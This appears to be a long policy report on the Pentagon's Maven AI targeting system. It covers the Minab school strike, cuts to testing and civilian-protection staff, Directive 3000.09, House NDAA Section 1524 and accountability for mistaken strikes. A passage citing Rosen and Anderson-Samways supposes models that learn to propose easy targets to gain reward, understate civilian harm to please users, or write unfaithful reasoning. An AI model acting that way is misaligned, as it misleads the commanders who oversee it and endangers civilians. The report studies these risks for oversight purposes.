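Suppose users override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, all correctly. Auditors check 100 of the 980 that users accepted and find five wrong. About 49 of the 980 are probably wrong, so users caught only 20 of roughly 69 errors, or 29 per cent. Because the sample is small, the number of missed errors could be anywhere from about 16 to 110, and the auditors would want to check more recommendations. A commander would still learn more from this rough figure than from the number of people who use Maven or how fast they work.

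### How the civilian-harm programme ended

Tests can show how often software mislabels a building. The civilian-harm programme dealt with who lived or worked near a target and whether the staff had misunderstood what the target was.

The Pentagon began the programme in August 2022, after years of civilian deaths in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. It planned to finish 133 actions by September 2025. Specialists in the commands studied civilian life around possible targets, and some worked as a "red team", arguing against the prevailing view. Central Command put both kinds of analyst into its targeting process during strikes on Yemen's Houthi movement, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026).

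The civilian-protection programme had problems before the cuts. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the programme's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Hiring was slow, and the committee in charge didn't decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024. The Joint Staff disputes the criticism of the committee.

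In early 2025 Hegseth gave commanders three options for the civilian-protection programme: cut 65 per cent of its staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close it. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, the mildest option. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three and asked to keep the whole programme. This account comes from *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation published by Defense One. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

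Hegseth had not formally announced a decision as of April 2026. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it to run the Center of Excellence, and in June it proposed a budget that cut most of the programme's posts. The Army stopped paying for the programme's database, and commands moved people to other jobs or stopped making plans.

By the start of the Iran war, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. The Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. The Department of War calls this a reduction of about two thirds, but by its own figures the reduction was 78 per cent. Two officials confirmed in July 2026 that the centre still had nine people, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*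 (2026).

Accounts agree that Central Command's team shrank to one person, but they differ on its earlier size. Admiral Cooper said it had ten people. Memos that ProPublica obtained listed 16 and set nine as the minimum the team needed to function. The larger number may include vacant or part-time posts. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the command had refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign, so the team may briefly have had more than one person. It isn't clear whether those people arrived before the first strikes.

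Eleven senators wrote to Hegseth in April 2026 that the Pentagon had reportedly closed the civilian-harm office at Joint Special Operations Command and taken specialists off the teams that develop targets (Office of Senator Luján, 2026).

Also in April, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, 35 per cent of its old size and close to the level nine commanders had accepted a year earlier. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it approved the plan. According to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*, a spokesperson said the Pentagon considers civilian protection in every phase of planning and "remains committed" to its responsibilities.

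In some of its last work before the cuts took full effect, the centre built two tools for Maven: a map layer showing the civilian surroundings of an operation, and an AI assistant that answers questions about them. In the 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise, the assistant cut the time civil-affairs staff needed to validate this information by 97 per cent. The centre gives no accuracy figure. Maps of schools and clinics also go out of date, as target records do, and need staff to keep them current.

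### What the inspector general could do

The inspector general can examine almost any part of the Pentagon and publish what it finds, but it can't make officials act. It sent officials a draft of its civilian-harm report in September 2025, five months before the Iran war, and published the final version on 13 May 2026. Policy officials had refused to let its staff watch a meeting of the programme's committee or use the tool that tracked progress.

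The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that the Joint Staff give commands sample materials, such as rules for positively identifying a target and training against cognitive bias. It also recommended a plan, with people and tools, to comply with the two laws on civilian harm. The Joint Staff replied that it already shared such materials. Colby saw no need for a plan, since the centre was still operating with full-time staff. The Inspector General answered that the centre has specific tasks under the law, so having staff there isn't enough, and left both recommendations unresolved.

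Just Security reports doubts about the independence of the inspector general's office, because the administration dismissed the previous inspector general and the successor had earlier ties to the administration. The Intercept (2026) reported that a former official at the centre called the report a "whitewash". The report still contradicts the Pentagon's leaders on whether they are complying with the law. The inspector general has also announced an evaluation of how Southern Command selects and strikes targets, which could produce the kind of evidence missing on Maven.

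### Duplication, delay and cost

Hegseth called the testing functions he cut "redundant" and said they slowed the delivery of weapons. Some evidence supports this. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and DOT&E itself wants to combine tests that companies, developers and the services now run separately. But GAO also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, which suggests that the cuts went well beyond duplicated work. Showing that independent testing of Maven was redundant would require published test results from another organisation, and there don't appear to be any.

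The Army's leaders made the same argument about the civilian-harm programme, but the Joint Staff and the commanders disagreed. The centre existed partly so that each command wouldn't need all the expertise itself. The Pentagon cut both the centre and the command teams, though avoiding overlap might have justified cutting one of them.

Delay is hard to measure from public records. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E approved 28 test strategies and 87 test plans and refused one of each. The office seems not to block many programmes, but these totals don't show how long approval took or what changes it required first. There is no public sign that it ever delayed Maven.

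The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year from the DOT&E cuts, according to MeriTalk. The order removed 49 people, so the saving is about $6 million per person. That is far more than their salaries, so most of the money must come from contracts and other test support. The whole civilian-harm programme cost an estimated $80 million a year, about 5 per cent of what the Pentagon requested for access to Maven in 2027.

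These savings are real, but nobody seems to have weighed them against what the Pentagon lost. According to Defense One, GAO found that the Pentagon had no plans to assess how its wider workforce cuts affected productivity. Hegseth also had a reason unrelated to efficiency for cutting the civilian-harm programme. Officials told ProPublica that he considered its work "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality".

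### What the cuts can explain about Minab

Central Command warned that cutting its civilian-protection team would lead to more misidentified targets. Hegseth cut the team, and the command then misidentified a school. This sequence fits the warning but doesn't prove that the team would have caught the error. The school's entry in the target database was already wrong when the programme began in 2022, and it wasn't corrected while the programme was at full strength.

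The team would have had a reasonable chance of identifying the building if it had reviewed the site. Given three eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, 16 people could have spent 23 minutes on each, long enough to look up a building that had its own website, while one person would have had less than a minute and a half. But nobody has shown that a full team would have reviewed every target, and commanders who reportedly overrode alerts about old records might have overruled the team too.

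Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the retreat from the programme contributed to more civilian casualties. That is plausible, but the United States also began new campaigns in those months and loosened its approach to the use of force, so casualties would probably have risen even with a full staff.

The DOT&E cuts have a weaker connection to Minab. The office apparently had no public evaluation of Maven under way, and it doesn't check individual targets. A realistic test at Central Command could have revealed that some staff expected Maven to flag old records, but even a larger office might not have run such a test.

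The effect of the cuts is much clearer in how the military handled reports of civilian harm after strikes. When Airwars tried to report civilian casualties from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, Southern Command had no way to receive the reports, and the Pentagon sent Airwars to the nine-person centre. Cooper told Congress in May that the military could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The cancelled database might have helped, but it may not have been ready by then, since the inspector general describes it in one place as on track for October 2025 and in another as still unusable in testing. The Center of Excellence had people trained to assess such cases, but officials there told The Intercept that the Pentagon had prevented them from investigating Minab.

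## The Pentagon's autonomy directive and the attempt to extend it

The Pentagon could shrink its testing and civilian-harm offices without changing its main policy on AI and the use of force, because that policy, Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons. It does not cover software that proposes targets for people to approve. In 2026 a House committee wrote a provision that would require the Pentagon to issue specific rules for such software, and in early December Congress was still negotiating the bill that contains it.

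### What the Directive covers

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. The directive classifies weapons by what they can do once activated. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further action by its operator, even if the operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous even though it steers itself. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed drones, mines, unguided bombs or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

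Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Directive sets no fixed level. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person need not control the weapon manually. People can exercise judgment earlier, when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who sends an autonomous munition over an empty stretch of desert for 20 minutes might therefore comply without seeing what it hits.

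The Directive is more specific about design. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the weapon is in, and switch its functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions and test it again if a change, such as further machine learning, alters how it operates. No comparable public rule covered the replacement of Claude inside Maven.

Autonomous weapons need a senior review in addition to the usual checks for a new weapon. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project before formal development begins. Before the weapon reaches the forces, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an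 urgent military need.

Several types of weapon are exempt from the senior review but must still meet the Directive's other requirements:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack while an operator supervises
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

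The exemption for defending bases and ships makes sense when a missile is seconds away. But it also covers the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, so the senior review would not have applied to Patriot, which shot down two coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

The Directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find possible targets, point them out to its operator and rank selected ones by priority, as long as the operator decides which to attack. A program that does this would have to meet the design and testing standards if it were built into a missile launcher, but apparently not if it ran at a headquarters 2,000 kilometres away and sent its list to the launcher's crew.

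In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the Directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. The House bill seems to rest on the same reading, since it lists such software separately from weapons. A lawyer could still argue that the headquarters program is part of the weapon system it serves.

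### One munition and a thousand proposals

Suppose a company builds a small munition that circles over a ten-kilometre square for half an hour, compares its camera images with pictures of air-defence radars, and dives on the first match. The crew chooses the square and the time, but the munition selects the target, so it needs the senior review before development and again before fielding.

The company could also install the same recognition model in Maven, where it would search satellite images and propose 1,000 radars as targets. Officers would approve the list, and ships would fire ordinary cruise missiles at the coordinates. Neither the software nor the missiles would need the senior review, because the software isn't a weapon and the missiles fly to coordinates that people approved.

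If the model mislabels one object in 100, a thousand of the munitions would hit 10 wrong objects. If staff catch eight of every ten errors, the thousand cruise missiles would hit two. Human approval makes each strike safer in this example, and the Directive is right to treat the munition as riskier per shot. But a command that works through the list of 1,000 should still expect to hit two wrong objects, while a unit that fires a single munition has a 1 per cent chance of hitting one.

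Whether a system needs senior review depends on who selects the target, not on how many targets the system proposes or how long anyone has to check them. If the officers had so little time that they caught no errors, the software would cause as many wrong strikes per thousand as the munition, but only the munition would need the review.

### Other rules that apply to decision support

The law of war applies whatever tools a commander uses. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for diplomats at the United Nations, lists attackers' main duties, which are to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and assess the expected civilian harm. The United States has not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out several of these duties, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual requires feasible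 precautions.

Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, including how much time a commander has. Human Rights Watch argues that a military can't excuse skipped precautions by citing time pressure it created itself, including by adopting AI to attack faster. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, and governments may dispute it. It fits the opening of the Iran campaign, when American leaders set their own deadline, better than it fits a Patriot crew.

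Targeting doctrine also applies to any target Maven proposes, including the requirements for validation and a commander's approval.

The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, cover all its uses of AI, in combat and elsewhere. They call for people to exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for AI, for systems to be traceable and reliable, and for users to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon does not appear to have formally withdrawn them.

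The White House issued a framework for AI in national security in October 2024. It prohibited some uses, labelled others "high-impact", and required agencies to test the high-impact ones and keep them under human oversight. President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, and it is unclear whether the framework still binds the Pentagon.

| Rule | What it asks of people using Maven | Minimum amount of human review |
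|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Feasible checks that a target is military; an assessment of expected civilian harm | None fixed; it depends on circumstances |
| Targeting doctrine | Validation and a commander's approval; vetting if the commander asks | Required steps, but no minimum time or evidence for each target |
| AI principles | Appropriate judgement and care | None |
| 2024 framework, if still in force | Human oversight of high-impact uses | No minimum time for each target |

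An officer who spends ten seconds on a target might well break the law of war if further checks were feasible. But an investigator would have to show that from the facts of the case, because none of these rules sets a minimum review time, an age limit for intelligence or a maximum number of targets per reviewer.

### The fiscal 2026 act and the AI Guardrails Act

Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year to set Pentagon policy and spending limits. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. It devotes a subtitle to AI (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

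Section 1533, the part most relevant to Maven, sets up a team from across the Pentagon to assess AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the team will develop a standard assessment framework, and they want the Pentagon to fund more testing in the meantime. A common framework could supply some of the missing error rates. But it would assess models, and a model that scores well can still mislead a staff that has two minutes per target. Other sections deal with AI security and with keeping out products from certain companies linked to foreign adversaries.

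In 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan proposed a separate bill, the AI Guardrails Act. It concerns lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance of Americans and the launch of nuclear weapons, so it overlaps with the two limits Anthropic had wanted in its contract. Like those limits, it would do little to restrict Maven's target proposals as long as a person approves each strike. It had not become law by early December.

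### What the House bill would require

Section 1524 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the Armed Services Committee reported it on 15 June, would give the defense secretary a year to update the Pentagon's policies, including Directive 3000.09. Besides weapons, the new policies would have to govern AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The bill's examples are systems for operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching munitions to targets) and recommending engagements, and Maven does most or all of these.

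The policies would need nine elements:

| Wording in the bill | What it could mean for Maven |
|---|---|
| Categories based on "mission context, autonomy, human involvement, and operational consequence" | Stricter rules for proposing targets than for ordering fuel |
| "appropriate and operationally responsive requirements for approval, validation, oversight, and authorized operational use" | Someone approves each use of the software, as well as its purchase |
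| "realistic and combat-effective requirements for operator intervention" | Staff can reject or override an output in the time they have |
| "procedures to identify the human commanders or operators responsible" | A named person for each use of force |
| "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability" | A record linking a detection to a strike |
| "criteria and procedures for rapidly fielding capabilities following material changes" | A quick route back into use after a new model or data source |
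| "risk mitigation measures and notifications" for conditional or temporary use | Limits and warnings on software still under trial |
| Testing and training suited to the risk, with training "to promote calibrated reliance" | Users learn when to trust the software and when to doubt it |
| "periodic review and reevaluation of approved systems and operational use cases" | Approval doesn't last for ever |

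The subcommittee's May draft of the provision, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, had a shorter list that did not mention command responsibility or calibrated reliance. Both additions address problems seen during the Iran campaign. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, and the government has still not made public who approved the Minab strike.

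The nine elements still leave the hardest decisions to the Pentagon. Three of them use the word "appropriate", which the Directive has left undefined for 14 years. None sets a minimum time for review or requires recent intelligence on a fixed target, so a Pentagon policy could satisfy all nine elements and let a reviewer approve a building as a target from a seven-year-old image.

The sixth element is also weaker than the subcommittee's summary suggests. The summary describes it as "rapid revalidation" after a change, which implies a new test, but the bill's text calls for rules on "rapidly fielding" the changed system. Testing comes under a separate element, and the bill doesn't explicitly require it after every material change.

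Section 1524 would not interrupt Maven, because it doesn't require the Pentagon to suspend any operation or programme while officials write the new policies. If the bill became law in December 2026, the policies would be due in December 2027. The secretary would tell Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 which systems and uses the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended. Those reports may be the most useful part of the section, since even a classified one would give Congress a regular list of systems and uses to ask about.

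Other sections of the bill would also help. One would start a pilot programme on technology for proving which person authorised a consequential action. Another would create a system for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. A third calls for a report on the civilian-harm investigation into the strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab.

Section 1523, by contrast, would write into law Hegseth's existing goal of deploying new AI models on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. Deployments would still have to follow every existing testing rule, so testing would formally take priority over speed. But the measurements the section requires cover how long officials take to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update AI. It also requires a registry that tracks performance, but no yearly figure on errors. Six extra weeks of testing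 a model would therefore make an office's figures look worse, and those figures might not show any mistakes the testing prevented.

### The Senate bill and the position in December

MeriTalk reports that the House committee approved its bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, after a 14-hour session. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), a Holland & Knight analysis published by Legal 500, says the full House passed its version in July. The Senate's version got through committee but stalled before a floor vote because Democrats objected to its spending level and to the war with Iran. Staff from the two chambers still began working out a joint text in September.

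The U.S. Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026) covers testing and software as part of procurement. One section would improve an alternative testing route for certain programmes, and another would withhold some money until the Pentagon reports on how it buys software and revises its approach. Either could affect how the Pentagon acquires a system like Maven, but neither corresponds to the House's rules for using such a system to propose targets. Field (2026) compares the two bills in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* and finds the House friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid, with many reporting requirements and limits on officials' travel until they meet set goals. To give Section 1524 more force, lawmakers could similarly cut the secretary's travel budget if the new policies are late.

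Holland & Knight's list of the main disputes between the House and Senate includes total spending, Iran, shipbuilding and the Pentagon's name, but not AI in targeting. The provision could survive because nobody seems to be trying hard to remove it, or negotiators could drop it without attracting much attention.

At the start of December the bill was not yet law. The firm thought enactment likely once negotiators had removed or changed the more partisan House provisions, but Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, doubted that Trump would sign a compromise. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. That timing ties Section 1524 to a much larger argument about money. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill, the next one will have to start again with a new bill, and Democrats, who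 have promised closer oversight of the Pentagon, will then control both chambers.

### Whether to regulate a recommendation like a weapon

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that holds hearings but doesn't write bills, heard three witnesses on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their testimony. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could spot a bad recommendation and step in before it did harm. She also said that AI in Ukraine had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that faster targeting can make it hard to tell whether anyone really exercised judgement before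 a strike.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain that human approval may come too late because the software has already chosen which facts to show, how to combine them and which options to rank, so the person decides within limits that the software set. They also list ways advanced models might go wrong without an obvious fault. If developers reward a model for targets that analysts confirm, it might learn to propose easy targets instead of important ones. A model that has learned to give answers its users like might understate civilian harm when a high estimate would complicate the mission. An enemy could feed it false sensor data. They say researchers have observed these kinds of failure in experiments and that such failures could plausibly affect military systems. That is a fair reason to test for them, but it doesn't show that Maven has them.

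A bad recommendation can do as much harm as a weapon's error, but the harm comes about less directly. A weapon that selects its own targets and misidentifies a bus as a radar will attack the bus, possibly with nobody in a position to stop it, whereas a recommendation to attack the bus does nothing until someone accepts it. In the experiments on automation bias, people accepted wrong advice anywhere from rarely to more than half the time, depending on their training and whether they could check the evidence. Decision support therefore needs to be tested with its users, at the pace they really work. Policies written under Section 1524 could treat decision support differently from weapons that select their own targets, because the bill calls for categories based partly on human involvement.

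Rosen and Anderson-Samways would go further than the House. They want the Directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI target proposals, and a careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage of targeting. If each review took ten minutes and there were six stages, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people each working an eight-hour shift. A large command could do that over two weeks but would struggle to do it in a day, so the review requirement would in effect limit how fast it could strike, which supporters might well see as the purpose. Human Rights Watch wants a complete moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. That would also stop uses that help find military targets more accurately.

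### How wide the rule should be

The main worry about Section 1524 is that it could slow down useful software. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the section would be a "big change". He pointed out that people with different expertise on a traditional planning staff check one another's work by arguing, and that nobody can question a model in the same way. Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, agreed that such systems need oversight by Congress, but worried that restrictions suited to today's software would stay in place after the software improved.

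The bill's wording gives some grounds for concern. The word "materially" applies only to "influence", so the bill covers any system that supports a decision on force, however small its part. Read literally, that could include an AI program that translates intercepted messages for a targeting team, or one that forecasts cloud over a target. If each of these needed the same approval as Maven's target proposals, reviewers would spend most of their time on software that rarely matters.

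The bill's wording may also be too narrow, because it covers systems "intended" for these purposes. A general chatbot on GenAI.mil is intended for office work. If a planner pastes in a list of sites and asks which to strike first, the chatbot is doing what the bill describes, but its makers could say they never intended that use.

The answer to both problems is to classify uses instead of products, which the bill partly does when it refers to "operational use cases". A language model could then need hardly any approval for translating a menu, a short test for summarising intelligence, and a full test with real users for proposing targets. This would also remove most of the delay. If Maven changed every week and each change needed a three-week review, reviewers working on one change at a time would finish about 17 of the year's 52. If only four changes a year affected how the software detects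 or ranks targets, and only those needed the long review, the reviews would take 12 weeks.

### Records of what the software did

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the Lantos Commission that the debate should cover not only how autonomous a system is but also whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said that statistical systems can produce very different outputs from slightly different inputs, and that it can be hard to work out later why they made a given recommendation.

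Several cases support his emphasis on audits. Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped find the target in the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Public accounts of Minab differ on whether staff received warnings or were waiting for warnings that never came. Knowing that people had selected the targets did not settle either question, but a record of what appeared on the screen and what each person did next might have.

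Such a record would need everything in an override log, including how long each person took, plus each model's version, the data it used, the date of that data, and any alerts. It wouldn't prove that anyone had thought about the target, since a file can stay open while its reader does something else. It also wouldn't prevent the first mistake or help the people hit by it, so a munition that selects its own targets still needs strict approval beforehand. For decision support, records would at least let a command correct problems before its next campaign, if someone regularly examines them.

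Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to keep the reasoning that language models write out as they work. That could help an investigator, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, so they ask for reasoning that is "faithful" as well as readable. A simpler safeguard is to keep the inputs and the exact software version so testers can rerun the same case. An image-detection model should then draw the same box, but a language model may give a different answer each time, so the command would also have to save the answer its staff read.

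## Who has answered for mistaken strikes

Records only help if somebody investigates, and the American military normally investigates its own mistaken strikes. Its handling of two strikes in Afghanistan, neither of which involved Maven, gives some idea of what to expect after Minab. In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz and killed at least 42 people. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) notes that the government called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake".

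### Three strikes and what followed

| | Kunduz hospital, 3 October 2015 | Kabul family, 29 August 2021 | Minab school, 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First admission | President Obama apologised after 4 days | Central Command admitted the mistake after 19 days | No formal acceptance of responsibility |
| Main investigator | An Army general from outside the command in Afghanistan | The Air Force inspector general | An unnamed general from outside Central Command |
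| Published | A long report with redactions, after 209 days | A summary, after 66 days | Nothing by 22 November, after 267 days |
| Discipline | 16 people, none by court martial | Nobody | None announced |
| Payments | $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury, plus $5.7 million towards a new hospital | Offered, with no amount announced | None announced |

The Kunduz crew meant to attack a building that the Taliban had seized. They took off without a full briefing and picked out the hospital because it resembled the building Afghan forces had described. Before firing, they sent its coordinates to a headquarters that had the hospital on its no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. Central Command's investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. They did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody had known that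 the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with punishments that included reprimands and removal from command. Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the hospital, thought the punishments far too light and had asked for an independent international inquiry.

Analysts followed a white car through Kabul for about eight hours before the strike because they believed its driver was preparing to attack the airport. The driver was an aid worker, and the containers he loaded held water. Central Command admitted the strike was a mistake a week after The New York Times published an investigation. The inspector general found errors, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes), but no violation of the law. He left discipline to the commanders, who recommended none, and the defense secretary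 agreed in December 2021.

A quick admission doesn't guarantee discipline. The Pentagon took three times as long to publish its findings on Kunduz as on Kabul, but it published far more and punished more people. It has so far published no findings on Minab and punished no one for it.

### The Minab findings since April

Fox News reported that Hegseth said in March, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." The investigating general sent findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May Admiral Cooper told a House committee that the inquiry was nearly finished and that the military would "own up to it". Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said the Pentagon used to accept initial responsibility before an investigation ended. It did so after the Kunduz and Kabul strikes. Cooper replied to Smith that this case was more complex than most because the school was "located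 on an active IRGC cruise missile base", according to *US Military Claims Iran Girls School Was Located On Active Missile Base*, a Reuters report syndicated by NDTV.

Cooper's description is hard to reconcile with the satellite images, which show a wall between the school and the base. The school's closeness to the base could explain how a missile aimed at the base hit the school instead, but it would not make the school a lawful target.

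In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen's sources suggest that leaders chose secrecy because they did not want a repeat of 2025. That year, the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting the president, and its director later lost his job. The official explanation is that the failures at Minab went back years and needed more study.

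In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff the report on the Iran school strike would not come out before the elections on 3 November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries that account, in which officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon said it was "ongoing". If Congress passes the House defence bill, the final report would be due within 30 days of the investigation's completion, so the Pentagon could postpone the deadline by keeping the investigation open.

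The elections passed without a release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional news report, said Washington had still not explained the causes of the strike. Citing The Atlantic, it also described a 3 March memo in which Hegseth barred the Pentagon from supporting congressional visits to Central Command's region without his personal approval. The Pentagon has turned down requests from Senators Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican.

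Congressional Democrats have signalled that they will investigate the handling of the war once they take over in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*. In September, Republican Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes the article of impeachment that links the school to Hegseth's cuts in civilian protection.

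Even a published report might not settle who was at fault. In December the Army discussed the findings of its inquiry into an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports that the inquiry recommended no discipline but had only looked into the facts, and that identifying misconduct would have required a different kind of investigation. If the Minab inquiry has the same limits, the lack of a disciplinary recommendation would not mean that nobody was at fault.

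### The UN mission's finding

The most detailed official finding from outside the two governments came on 17 September from a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council. The council created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's treatment of protesters, and its report also accuses Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the investigators interviewed 73 people for the whole report and studied satellite images, videos and munitions. They counted seven detonation points across the school and the base and concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact".

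The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at a sports complex in the city of Lamerd, where 22 people died. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. At Minab, the mission wrote, the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

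Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that in the law of war, "indiscriminate" attacks include any attack not directed at a specific military objective. The term can therefore apply to a guided missile that hit the building it was aimed at. The mission could accept that Americans believed the school was part of a base and still find the attack indiscriminate. To call it a crime, the mission also had to judge what those people knew or ignored. Al-Ahed News' *UN Finds ‘Reasonable Grounds’ for US War Crimes in Iran* reports that the mission judged American conduct to have gone beyond negligence. Al-Ahed is a partisan outlet, and Lotz's account does not mention that judgement.

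The US government rejected the report. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a White House spokesperson accused the council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. What the mission wrote about Iran weakens the charge of bias. American officials never answered the mission's three letters (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*), so the investigators could not question the people who approved the target. This gap matters more than the alleged bias, because it left the investigators with much better evidence of where the missiles landed than of what anyone at Central Command had in mind.

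The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. The UN Security Council could refer the case to the court, but the United States could veto the referral. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction, but that would expose its own officials to prosecution.

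### An officer who saw no warning

A hypothetical major approves a building as a naval depot because the database lists it as one and Maven shows no warning. The building is a school, and the newest picture in its folder is seven years old. Each route to accountability depends on a different question about the major.

| Route | What someone would have to show | How it applies to the major |
|---|---|---|
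| Administrative discipline | More likely than not, the officer fell short of the job's standards | An order or checklist required a look at the picture's date |
| Dereliction of duty, under military criminal law | Beyond reasonable doubt, the officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it | Checking the date was this major's job, not only the analysts' |
| War crime | Intent to attack civilians or, on a wider view, recklessness | The major knew it was a school, or saw a serious risk and went ahead |
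| Command responsibility | A subordinate committed a crime, and the commander knew or should have known and failed to act | It reaches the major's superior, but only if the major or another subordinate committed a crime |
| State responsibility | The country broke an international obligation | The staff failed to make a feasible check, whoever was at fault |
| Condolence payment | American action harmed a civilian | The major's conduct hardly matters |

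Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* considers dereliction of duty the most realistic criminal charge for the Minab school strike, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The offence, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, covers negligence as well as wilful neglect. But on Just Security's reading it applies only to people in uniform, which would exclude a civilian analyst or a Palantir engineer. A prosecutor must also tie the failure to one person. Just Security writes that targeting officers, lawyers and the commander share the duty to verify, so each can blame the others.

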